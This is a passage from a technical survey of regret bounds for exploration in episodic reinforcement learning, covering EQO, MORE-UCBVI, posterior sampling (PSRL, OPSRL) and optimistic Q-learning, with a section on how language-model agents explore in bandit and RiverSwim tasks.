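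The same proof gives smaller bounds on easier problems, even if the agent does not know they are easier. Let $v^*$ be the optimal value averaged over starting states. The expected regret is at most $\min\{\sqrt{H^2SAKv^*},\,Kv^*\}$, up to logarithms. If even the best policy earns only a hundredth of the maximum H, the first term is a tenth of the usual rate. The matching lower bound uses a problem in which each episode leads to a hard subproblem with probability p and otherwise to a branch without rewards. Only about pK episodes give the agent any information, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SA\cdot pK}$.

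If the agent minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, a similar bound holds, with the lowest achievable cost in place of $v^*$ and an extra term $H^2SA$. Another bound depends on $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$, the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any policy. The regret is at most $\sqrt{HSAK\,\mathrm{Var}_{\max}} + H^2SA$, up to logarithms. In a deterministic problem, $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is zero and only $H^2SA$ is left. This term is 2,000 in the example, roughly the regret from trying everything once, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it.

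The pile argument fails if transitions are the same at every step. The agent would then pool its data from all steps, so the model at step $h$ and the value estimates for later steps would come from the same piles. Labelling each state with its step restores the separation but increases the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. For step-independent transitions, no known algorithm reaches the optimal rate without a burn-in.

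### EQO: estimates that may be slightly too low

All the algorithms so far keep their estimates at or above the true optimal values with high probability, which requires a bonus that tracks the variance. EQO (exploration via quasi-optimism), which Lee and Oh designed for step-independent transitions, uses a simpler bonus, c/N, with one constant c for all states and actions.

The idea is to split the usual variance bonus in two. For any λ > 0, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

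$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\ell}{N}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{4H}\,\mathrm{Var} + \frac{H\ell}{\lambda N}.$$

The left side is the size of the estimation error. EQO's bonus covers only the part proportional to 1/N and ignores the part proportional to the variance, so an estimate can end up too low. But the ignored parts add up along an episode, and the variances along the optimal policy's path total at most $H^2$. The shortfall is therefore at most of order λH. With the constants worked out, Lee and Oh prove that

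$$V_h^k(s) + \tfrac32\lambda H \;\ge\; V_h^*(s)$$

for all steps, states and episodes, with high probability. They call this quasi-optimism.

The choice of λ trades exploration against exploitation. Over K episodes, the shortfall adds regret of order λHK, and the bonuses, each of order H/(λN), add HSA/λ up to logarithms. When λ is of order $\sqrt{SA/K}$, both terms are of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, the optimal rate for step-independent transitions.

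In the example with K = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, c is about 3,100. The bonus is larger than a Hoeffding bonus for the first 15,000 visits to a state–action pair and smaller afterwards. By 500,000 visits, the average per pair in this example, it is about a sixth of the Hoeffding bonus, so the agent explores more at first and then reduces its exploration faster.

The full bound is

$$38H\sqrt{SAK\,\ell_1\ell_2} + 256\,HS^2A\,\ell_1'(1+\ell_2),$$

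where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_1'$ are essentially log(HSA/δ) and $\ell_2$ is log(1 + HK/(SA)). For the example, this is less than HK after about 32 million episodes. The best constants for UCBVI, from Drago and colleagues, require about five billion. Lee and Oh also need a weaker assumption than the other papers. A single reward may be as large as H, and an episode's total may exceed H, as long as the optimal expected total does not.

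Lee and Oh tested EQO on RiverSwim with 30 and 40 states, for 100,000 episodes, against UCRL2, UCBVI, EULER, MVP and another near-optimal algorithm. EQO had the lowest regret and took less computing time. They also remark that several algorithms with near-optimal guarantees do worse in practice than UCRL2, whose guarantee is weaker. RiverSwim is only one family of problems, but these results fit the calculation above. For the newer algorithms, runs of this length are well inside the range where constants and logarithms dominate.

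### Why a fixed logarithm always costs something

Even without its burn-in term, every upper bound so far exceeds the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Zamir and colleagues collected these factors for expected regret at large K and converted all the results to step-dependent transitions. The last column gives the factor for the example at K = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Factor above $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Value |
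|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | log K | 14 |
| EULER | $(\log K)^3$ | 2,600 |
| MVP (2021) | log K | 14 |
| Modified MVP | $(\log K)^{5/2}$ | 710 |
| EQO | $\sqrt{\log(HSA)\log K}$ | 8.6 |
| MORE-UCBVI | 1 | 1 |

The modification that removed MVP's burn-in made its logarithmic factor worse, because of the union bound over profiles.

Zamir and colleagues trace part of the factor to the bonus itself. An optimistic algorithm needs bonuses of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\ell/N}$ with $\ell = \log(K/\delta)$. A bound on expected regret requires δ of about 1/K, so $\ell$ is of order log K. The regret includes the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, and since $\ell$ is the same in every bonus, it comes out of the sum:

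$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\ell}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\ell}\cdot\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

A sharper proof could lower the power of the logarithm, but Zamir and colleagues argue that it can't remove the factor $\sqrt{\log K}$, because the bonus itself is too large. As evidence, they cite a 2021 proof by Anand Kalvit and Assaf Zeevi that the bandit algorithm UCB, whose bonus also has a fixed logarithm, has regret above the optimal rate.

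### MORE-UCBVI

In bandits, MOSS removed the logarithm by putting the visit count inside it. Zamir and colleagues carried the idea over to episodes in October 2026 with MORE-UCBVI, short for "minimax optimal regret in expectation with UCBVI". It is UCBVI with a different bonus, the larger of

$$\sqrt{\frac{64\,\tilde\sigma^2}{N}\,\max\Big\{1,\log\frac{B}{N\tilde\sigma^2}\Big\}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4096\,H^2SL}{N},$$

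with $B = HK/(SA)$ and $L = \log(10HS^2AK^4)$. Here $\tilde\sigma^2$ is a deliberately high estimate of the variance of the next value: twice the empirical variance, or 2 if that is larger, plus $64H^2SL/N$. As N grows, the logarithm shrinks until it reaches 1.

B is the product of a typical visit count and a typical variance. If the agent spreads its visits evenly, each combination of step, state and action gets K/(SA) of them. The variances along an episode add up to order $H^2$, so they average about H per step. Once a combination has a typical number of visits and a typical variance, its logarithm is 1. Only combinations with few visits or low variance still have a large logarithm.

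Adding up these bonuses no longer produces a logarithm. For a combination with variance q, the first B/q bonuses sum to at most $6\sqrt B$, by comparison with an integral, and every later bonus is at most $q/\sqrt B$, up to constants. Over all combinations this gives

$$HSA\sqrt B + \frac{H^2K}{\sqrt B},$$

and with B = HK/(SA) both terms equal $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. In the example, B is 500,000 and each term is about 141,000.

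The variance inside the logarithm matters as much as the visit count. Without it, the first sum would run to B visits instead of B/q and have size $\sqrt{qB}$. Since q can be as large as order $H^2$, the total could be larger by a factor of H.

### Limiting the damage from low estimates

The smaller bonus does not guarantee optimism. Zamir and colleagues first bound how far a single estimate can fall short. For independent draws with variance $\sigma^2$, they consider a bonus with the logarithm log(1/(nδ)) and prove that the sample average plus bonus ever falls more than Δ below the true mean, at any sample size n, with probability at most

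$$16\,\delta\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{\text{range}}{\Delta}\Big).$$

The first part dominates. Integrating it over Δ, with probabilities capped at 1, gives an expected shortfall of at most about $8\sigma\sqrt\delta$. MORE-UCBVI's logarithm corresponds to $\delta = \sigma^2/B$, so the expected shortfall at one combination is of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt B$. The inequality holds for all n at once, so the proof doesn't need a union bound over the number of visits, which would bring back a logarithm.

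The remaining danger is that shortfalls might grow as backward induction carries them to earlier steps. In the usual proof, monotonicity rules them out altogether: if the estimate at step h + 1 is optimistic, so is the one at step h. Here the estimate at step h + 1 may be too high in some states and too low in others. Zamir and colleagues replace monotonicity with a stability lemma. For any distribution p over next states, any count n and any two value functions V and V′ between 0 and H,

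$$pV + b(p,n,V) \;\ge\; pV' + b(p,n,V') - \Big(1+\frac{1}{16H}\Big)\,p\,(V'-V)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. With V as the agent's estimate and V′ as $V^*$, this means that a shortfall at step h + 1 causes at most the same average shortfall at step h, enlarged by 1/(16H). Even with the other small losses in the proof, the enlargement over H steps is at most a factor of 2.

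The average in the lemma uses the empirical model, so unrolling the lemma over the whole episode would weight each shortfall by a probability that depends on the same data as the shortfall. The proof therefore uses half of the bonus to cover the error from replacing the empirical probabilities with the true ones. The shortfall at the start of an episode is then at most twice a weighted sum of the shortfalls at individual combinations, where each weight is the probability that the optimal policy visits that combination in the true problem. Because these weights are fixed, the expected value of the sum depends only on the expected shortfall at each combination, and the proof doesn't have to show that all the estimates are good at once.

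The variances along the optimal policy's path add up to order $H^2$, so the expected shortfall per episode is of order $H^2/\sqrt B$, which is 0.14 in the example. Over $K$ episodes, this totals $H^2K/\sqrt B = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$, the same as the bonuses. A larger $B$ would reduce the shortfall but increase the bonuses.

Zamir and colleagues developed the problem and most of the proof ideas themselves, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra helped them remove two logarithmic factors. Putting the variance inside the logarithm removed a factor of log H, and the stability lemma removed a factor of log S.

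### The theorem and its limits

The main theorem is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(K)] \le O\big(\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A(\log K)^2\big).$$

For large K, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, which no earlier bound did.

The second term is a burn-in term like those in earlier bounds. In the example with K = 1,000,000, the first term is 141,000 and the second is 200,000 × 191, or about 38 million, while the trivial bound HK is only 10 million. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the trivial one after about 4.7 million episodes, and its second term falls below its first after about 1.2 trillion.

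The constants in the algorithm raise these numbers further. The part of the bonus with the factor 4096 is still about 267 after a million visits. An estimate can leave its cap only once the bonus is below 1, because until then the next step's estimates are at their caps too. So in a run of a million episodes, every action looks equally good in every state throughout, and the agent learns nothing. No estimate could change in a run shorter than about 360 million episodes. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect that they could be much smaller.

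The theorem bounds only expected regret, so it doesn't directly bound the probability of an unusually bad run. The algorithm also needs K in advance, since both B and L contain it. But an agent that doesn't know K can restart the algorithm for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, which multiplies the leading term by at most about 3.4 and adds one more logarithm to the second term. Unlike the modified MVP, MORE-UCBVI assumes that the agent knows the rewards.

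Zamir and colleagues leave open how to shorten the burn-in and how to handle step-independent transitions. The modified MVP achieves the right rate for every K up to a factor of $(\log K)^{5/2}$, while MORE-UCBVI has no logarithm in its leading term but needs a very long run to reach the right rate. No algorithm yet achieves the right rate for every K without a logarithm in the leading term.

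## PSRL: acting on one sampled model

The algorithms so far all use an exploration bonus, and oversized bonuses cause much of their regret in runs of practical length. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) has no bonus. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be facing, and updates it with what it observes to get a posterior. In each episode the agent takes four steps.

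1. Draw one MDP at random from the posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that MDP by backward induction.
3. Play this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with the observed rewards and transitions.

Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000 as an extension of Thompson's rule for bandits. It remained a heuristic until 2013, when Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved a regret bound for it and named it PSRL in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*.

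In a tabular problem, the usual prior gives each combination of step, state and action an independent Dirichlet distribution over the next-state probabilities. The agent stores one number per possible next state for each combination, and after each transition it adds 1 to the number for the state it reached. With only two possible next states, the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution.

In the two-step problem from the first section, action a is worth 0.8 and action b is worth 0.4 + 0.6p, where p is the probability that b leads to the good state. Action b is better if p is above 2/3. Suppose the agent knows everything except p and starts with a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1. In the first episode, a PSRL agent has a 1/3 chance of drawing a p above 2/3 and playing b. Now suppose b has led to the good state in six of ten tries, as in the UCBVI example. The posterior average of p is 7/12, which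 makes b worth 0.75. An agent that planned with this average would keep playing a, like UCBVI without its bonus. The PSRL agent still draws a p above 2/3 in 29% of episodes, so it keeps trying b. After 700 successes in 1,000 tries, it plays b in about 99% of episodes. If the true p were 0.5, it would play b in well under 0.1% of episodes after 50 successes in 100 tries.

The agent therefore plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. For bandits, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that this rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as any other strategy, on average over the prior. A mistake is any pull of a suboptimal arm, however small its gap. The proof requires independent arms that change only when the agent plays them, which rules out most MDPs.

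### One draw per episode

Consider a corridor of 20 steps. At each step the agent can walk on or leave. Leaving gives a reward of 0.6 and no further reward that episode. The reward at the far end is either always 1 or always 0, each with prior probability 1/2. An agent that plans with the average expects 0.5 at the end, so it always leaves and never learns the reward there. Until the PSRL agent learns that reward, it has a 1/2 chance in each episode of sampling a model in which the reward is 1. When it does, it walks all 20 steps and learns the true reward. This takes two episodes on average, and the expected total regret is 0.5.

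If the agent instead drew a new model at every step, it would need 20 favourable draws in a row to reach the end, which happens about once in a million episodes. If the reward there is 1, the agent loses 0.4 in each episode until it gets there. Thompson sampling for bandits draws a new model before every pull. Osband and Van Roy (2016) point out in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that earlier experiments did the same in MDPs and so tested a faulty version of PSRL.

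### An identity in place of optimism

Let $M^*$ be the true MDP and $M_k$ the one the agent draws before episode $k$. Suppose $M^*$ is drawn at random from the agent's prior. Then, given everything the agent has observed, $M^*$ and $M_k$ have the same distribution, the posterior. The two MDPs usually differ, but any quantity computed from an MDP and the history has the same average whether the MDP is $M^*$ or $M_k$.

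Write $V_M^\pi$ for the expected reward of policy π in MDP M, and $V_M^*$ for that of its optimal policy. Since $\pi^k$ is optimal for $M_k$, the regret of episode k is

$$V^*_{M^*} - V^{\pi^k}_{M^*} = \big(V^*_{M^*} - V^*_{M_k}\big) + \big(V^{\pi^k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi^k}_{M^*}\big).$$

The first bracket averages to zero by the identity. In the UCBVI proof, optimism makes the corresponding difference at most zero with high probability. The second bracket compares the sampled model with the true one on the policy the agent plays. The first episode in the corridor has four equally likely cases:

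| End pays | End pays in the sampled model | Regret | First bracket | Second bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row the agent is too pessimistic, which an optimistic algorithm would avoid. On average, the overestimate in the third row cancels this underestimate.

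To bound the second bracket, Osband and colleagues use UCRL2's set of plausible models, which contains the true MDP with high probability. The history determines this set, so the sampled MDP lies in it with the same probability, and two models in the set can differ by at most its width. The resulting Bayesian regret bound holds for any prior and is of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ for step-independent transitions, up to logarithms, which is UCRL2's rate. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) had already linked Thompson sampling to UCB in this way for bandits.

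The set of plausible MDPs appears only in the proof, so a loose set weakens PSRL's guarantee without changing what the agent does. Osband and Van Roy generalised the argument to show that if an optimistic algorithm plans over a set of plausible MDPs and its regret bound depends on the set's width, PSRL has a Bayesian regret bound at most twice as large, plus a constant.

### From the UCRL2 rate to the minimax rate

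UCBVI's better bound does not carry over to PSRL in this way. Goo and Hong (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that UCBVI's optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP, so the argument has no set of models to use. For nine years, sharper bounds for PSRL required restrictions on the prior.

Osband and Van Roy assumed independent Dirichlet priors. After n observations of an action, the sampled average of a fixed value function with range H is then no more spread out than a normal variable with variance of about $H^2/n$, however many states there are. This removes a factor of $\sqrt S$ from the regret bound and gives $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ for step-independent transitions, which is $\sqrt H$ above the minimax rate. They conjectured that PSRL attains the minimax rate, reasoning that the variances along an episode can't all be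 large at once.

Another line of work bounds regret using how much the agent learns per unit of regret. In 2022, Botao Hao and Tor Lattimore used this approach to claim a regret rate for PSRL, but a year later Ahmadreza Moradipari and colleagues found an error in the proof. Their corrected version requires independent priors for each step, among other conditions, and adds a start-up term that depends on the prior.

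In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, up to logarithmic factors, for step-dependent transitions and any prior.

| Result | Transitions | Prior | Bayesian regret | Factor above the minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Same at every step | Any | $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy | Same at every step | Independent Dirichlet | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
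| Moradipari and colleagues | Step-dependent | Independent steps, with further conditions | $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ plus a start-up cost | $\sqrt H$ |
| Goo and Hong | Step-dependent | Any | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 1 |

"Any prior" includes correlated priors. For example, an agent might believe that if the floor is slippery in one room, it is slippery in every room. A single fall then changes its beliefs about many states at once, and the independence assumed in the sharper proofs no longer holds.

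### The empirical reference and the three-part split

Subtracting the Bellman equations of the sampled and the true MDP turns the second bracket into a sum of one-step errors along the agent's path. Errors in the rewards are easy to bound. The transition error at one step is $(P^k - P)V^k$, where $P^k$ and $P$ are the next-state probabilities in the sampled and the true MDP, and $V^k$ is the optimal value function of the sampled MDP at the next step. Because $P^k$ and $V^k$ come from the same draw, they can depend on each other. A bound that holds for every possible value function would handle this dependence, but it introduces the factor $\sqrt S$ that made UCRL2 inefficient.

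Goo and Hong insert a third model between the two, the empirical model $\hat P$ from the visit counts. The agent doesn't use it; it only serves as a reference in the proof. The error then splits into three parts:

$$(P^k-P)V^k = (P^k-\hat P)V^k + (\hat P-P)V^* + (\hat P-P)(V^k-V^*).$$

The first two parts each pair an MDP with its own optimal value function, which is fixed once the MDP is fixed, so Bernstein's inequality applies. Say that a candidate MDP passes a test if the average of its optimal value function over the observed next states is within Bernstein's margin of the value the MDP predicts. The true MDP passes with high probability. The history determines which MDPs pass, so the sampled MDP passes with the same probability. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover all possible MDPs at once, which removes the factor $\sqrt S$ from the first two parts.

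The third part pairs the empirical error with the difference between the two value functions, which depends on the data. Here the proof does use a bound for every value function, of order $\sqrt{S\,\mathrm{Var}(V^k-V^*)/N}$. If these variances added up to $H^2$ in every episode, the total would be

$$\sqrt{S\cdot H^2K\cdot HSA}=\sqrt{H^3S^2AK},$$

which is too large by $\sqrt S$. But the variance of the difference is small when the two models nearly agree. By the same telescoping as in the UCBVI proof, its sum over an episode is at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret in that episode. Let W be the total of these errors and regrets over all K episodes. The third part is then of order

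$$\sqrt{S\cdot HW\cdot HSA} = \sqrt{H^2S^2A\,W} \le \tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 H^2S^2A.$$

With suitable constants, we can move the term in W to the other side of the inequality, which leaves a term of order $H^2S^2A$ that does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors.

So PSRL's bound still has a burn-in term. In the example with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, the leading term exceeds it after about $S^3AH$ = 20,000 episodes if we ignore logarithms, as for the 2021 version of MVP. With the theorem's logarithms included but constants still ignored, this takes about 15 million episodes.

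### What a Bayesian guarantee leaves out

The theorem bounds regret averaged over the prior, so regret can still be large on an MDP with low prior probability. Suppose that, in the corridor, the prior gives a probability of only 1/1,000 that the end gives reward 1. The agent then walks to the end about once in 1,000 episodes. If the end gives reward 1, the expected regret is about 400, although the Bayesian regret is only about 1. An agent whose prior rules out the true MDP may never find the best policy.

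Osband and colleagues do prove a guarantee for individual cases. For any set of MDPs with positive prior probability, regret divided by $T^\alpha$ goes to zero in probability for every α above 1/2. But the underlying bound is inversely proportional to the set's prior probability, so it is a weak guide to how long the agent needs on an unlikely problem. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a different sampling method when the aim is to return a single good policy.

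The theorem also assumes that the agent can draw from the exact posterior. With independent Dirichlet distributions this takes little computation, and planning requires solving only one known MDP per episode. If the prior has many correlations, the posterior may have no simple formula, and Goo and Hong leave approximate sampling and planning open. One tractable case outside tables uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, to model how a continuous state changes. For this case, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) proves a Bayesian regret bound of order $H\sqrt{\gamma T}$, where γ measures how much the agent's observations are expected to reveal about the dynamics. Since random noise can push the state arbitrarily far, the paper first shows that, with high probability, the visited states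 stay in a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with T. It still assumes an exact planner. Other work, such as *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025), uses no model.

### OPSRL: several draws for a worst-case bound

An identity about averages is not enough to prove a bound for every MDP, and several modified versions of PSRL bring optimism back. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) presents one called OPSRL, which differs from PSRL in two ways. The agent first widens the Dirichlet posterior, in effect by counting each observation as a fraction of one, so that a draw has a reasonable chance of overestimating the true value. It then draws several candidates for each combination of step, state and action, and plans with the one that has the highest value.

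The number of candidates needed per update grows only with the logarithm of the problem size. If each candidate reaches the true value with probability at least 0.1, all J candidates fall short with probability at most $0.9^J$. The running example, with a million episodes, has 200 combinations and therefore 200 million updates, and about 225 candidates per update keep the total probability of failure below 1%. The usual optimistic proof then applies, and Tiapkin and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, up to logarithms, with high probability on every MDP once K is large enough. Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia had used several draws from a widened posterior in 2017 for agents that are never reset, and *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) extends OPSRL to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

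In practice the extra draws may not matter. When Osband and Van Roy gave PSRL several sampled models and let it plan with the highest values among them, its regret hardly changed but computing time rose. Tiapkin and colleagues considered it an open question whether a single draw from the unwidened posterior gives a high-probability regret bound on every MDP, and Goo and Hong's theorem doesn't answer it.

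### Simulated comparisons with optimism

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 on six-state RiverSwim and on random MDPs with ten states and five actions. They ran 20 simulations of 10,000 steps each.

| Problem | Regret of PSRL | Regret of UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
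| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The random MDPs favour PSRL because they are drawn from its prior. (Their rewards aren't limited to between 0 and 1, so regret can exceed one per step.) PSRL's advantage is even larger on RiverSwim, which is not a typical draw from the prior.

Osband and Van Roy tested how regret grows with the size of the problem. They used a chain with N states and N steps per episode, a design now called DeepSea. The agent has to go right at every step, and every other policy earns nothing on average. N ranged from 2 to 100, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes. They measured learning time as the number of episodes until the average regret per episode falls to 0.1. If regret is of order $\sqrt{BK}$, the learning time is proportional to B. UCRL2's rate gives $H^3S^2 = N^5$, the bound they had proved for PSRL gives $N^4$, and the conjectured rate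 gives $N^3$. The measured learning times followed $N^5$ for UCRL2 and $N^3$ for PSRL almost exactly, so doubling the chain multiplied them by about 32 and 8, respectively. A variant that adds normal noise to the Q-values instead of sampling transitions followed $N^4$.

These chains are far from typical under the prior, but every run of PSRL found the optimal policy. Shrinking UCRL2's confidence sets by a constant factor sometimes lowered its regret but did not change the exponent. Neither study ran UCBVI, so the results show that PSRL outperformed UCRL2, not that it outperforms optimistic algorithms in general. Osband and Van Roy also argued that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable, but this was wrong for tabular problems, where UCBVI attains the minimax rate for large K with ordinary backward induction.

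PSRL can also explore more than a problem requires. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) simulates an online retailer that chooses advertising bids and discounts over 500 seasons. When the true model was drawn from the prior, PSRL's regret was about 109, compared with 74 for an agent that always played the best plan for its average model. That agent's ordinary bids already produced the clicks it needed to correct its beliefs, so deliberate exploration was unnecessary. A sampler that draws more than once per season had the lowest regret, about 34. Keeping one draw for a whole episode helps when exploration takes many coordinated steps, as in the corridor, but this problem seems to need little such coordination.

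### Do language models explore?

A language model that chooses actions and reads their results in its prompt faces the same trade-off but has no explicit algorithm for handling it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how these models typically fail in bandits by being greedy, repeatedly choosing an arm that has given high rewards and neglecting the rest. Fine-tuning on examples or with reinforcement learning improves the results. A greedy agent can be lucky in a short run, so *DORA Explorer* (2026) also counts suffix failures, the runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm in the second half.

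*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows that a model's exploration can depend on the names of the arms. It tests Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The arms are labeled with random strings, with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in the correct order, or with those words but the first and last swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the largest possible regret, averaged over ten runs with noiseless rewards. UCB, which doesn't see the labels, has a regret of 0.15.

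| Model | Random strings | Correct rank labels | Swapped rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Without noise, trying each arm once reveals the best one, so a score of 0.79 means that the model mostly failed to try the alternatives or ignored the results. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo scored 1.00 with swapped labels, meaning it chose the worst arm every time. The labels act like a far too confident prior. Gemini was much more robust, but its regret still rose to 0.56 when the clothing labels contradicted general knowledge.

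A language model can be made to carry out PSRL instead of being left to explore on its own. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) splits the algorithm into three language model calls. The first keeps a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. The second uses this description to write one plausible version of the environment. The third chooses actions that would be optimal if that version were true. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

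On a bandit with five arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, GPT-4o in this role had lower regret over 100 pulls than ordinary Thompson sampling. This result comes from only 20 runs, at a temperature of 1.2 (temperature controls how random the model's output is). At a temperature of 1 or below, the "random" draws tended to favour whichever arm had given the most reward so far, so the agent was nearly greedy.

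RiverSwim was harder for the agent. With three states and six steps per episode, GPT-4o's regret grew almost linearly. It misread probabilities, planned badly and occasionally dropped a transition from its notes. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, the agent's regret was on par with ordinary PSRL over 40 runs. A simpler agent that received all past episodes in its prompt settled for the small downstream reward in 60% of runs. But with four states and 20 steps per episode, the o1-mini agent's regret grew linearly. It kept the visit counts correctly, but its sampled models still gave noticeable probability to impossible transitions, and it often chose bad actions even when the sampled model was accurate.

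The method did better where the environment was deterministic and a short description was enough. In one task, the agent had eight attempts to find a three-digit code, with feedback on each digit, and only had to keep track of which codes were still possible. It had lower regret than three other language-model designs, both in this task and in the word game Wordle. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 improved every design in Wordle, but the best of the other designs with DeepSeek-R1 was still not significantly better than the PSRL agent with GPT-4o. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) concludes that the language-model version retains PSRL's efficient exploration, but this is too strong given how the agent did in the four-state river.

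In these studies, o1-mini did better than GPT-4o on the three-state river, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better than earlier models on most of the misleading labels. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Arumugam and Griffiths expected a better model to overcome the four-state failure too, but the 2026 bandit results can't settle that because a bandit requires no planning.

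## Optimistic Q-learning: exploring without a model

UCBVI, MVP and PSRL all store a model of $HS^2A$ numbers, or 20 million for a problem with 1,000 states, two actions and ten steps. A table of Q-values for the same problem has only $HSA$ = 20,000 entries. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores only this table and a few extra numbers per entry. Jin and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if its memory grows more slowly than $S^2AH$, no matter how long it runs.

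Q-learning also saves computing time. Backward induction on the large problem takes about 20 million operations per episode. Q-learning updates only one table entry per step, so it takes about HA = 20 operations per episode.

For a long time, it was unclear how much these savings increased regret. As the combination lock showed, Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration can need exponentially many episodes. Delayed Q-learning, a variant from 2006, has a guarantee that translates into regret of order $T^{4/5}$. At that rate, taking four times as many steps reduces the average loss by only a quarter, compared with a half under $\sqrt T$ regret. In 2018, Jin and colleagues introduced the first model-free algorithm with a $\sqrt T$ guarantee that didn't rely on a simulator.

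### The algorithm

Every entry of the table starts at H. At step h in state s, the agent takes the action a with the largest $Q_h(s,a)$ and observes the reward and the next state s′. If this is its n-th visit to the combination, it updates

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_n\big[r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_n\big], \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

with $V_h(s) = \min\{H, \max_a Q_h(s,a)\}$ and a bonus $b_n = c\sqrt{H^3\ell/n}$, where c is a constant and $\ell$ a logarithm.

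The bracketed term is the target, and $\alpha_n$ is the learning rate. UCBVI averages over all next states with its estimated probabilities, while Q-learning uses the value of the one next state it reached. It takes that value from the current table and never corrects old targets. For H = 10, the learning rate is 1 on the first visit, which erases the initial value. It falls to 0.55 on the tenth visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.011 on the thousandth.

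### Why the rate 1/n fails

The obvious learning rate, 1/n, makes the estimate a plain average of all past targets, including early ones computed from next-state values that were far too high because the agent had little data.

Suppose every episode follows the same path, so that each entry on it has had n updates after n episodes. Suppose also that the bonuses at each step add an overestimate of $\beta/\sqrt n$. This is the whole error at the last step. One step earlier, the estimate also includes the average of the overestimates in its n targets. Since the average of $1, 1/\sqrt2, \dots, 1/\sqrt n$ is about $2/\sqrt n$, this adds about $2\beta/\sqrt n$, for a total of about $3\beta/\sqrt n$. Each earlier step likewise doubles the error from the step after it and adds its own bonus, so the overestimate at the first step is about $(2^H-1)\beta/\sqrt n$, or $1{,}023\,\beta/\sqrt n$ for H =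 10.

With the rate (H+1)/(H+n), the i-th of n targets has a weight of about $\frac{H+1}{n}(i/n)^H$. For H = 10, the most recent tenth of the visits gets about 69% of the weight, and the first half gets 0.05%. Averaging the old overestimates multiplies them by 1.05 instead of 2, and the total overestimate at the first step is about $12.4\,\beta/\sqrt n$.

Forgetting old targets makes the estimate noisier. For H = 10, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over n/5.8 visits, so the bonus has to be 2.4 times as large. The overestimate is then about $30\,\beta/\sqrt n$, still 34 times smaller than with the rate 1/n. Since the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, an agent using the rate 1/n would need about 1,200 times as many visits to reach the same accuracy. With a rate that falls more slowly, such as $1/\sqrt n$, the agent forgets too quickly, and after 10,000 visits its estimate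 relies on only the last few hundred.

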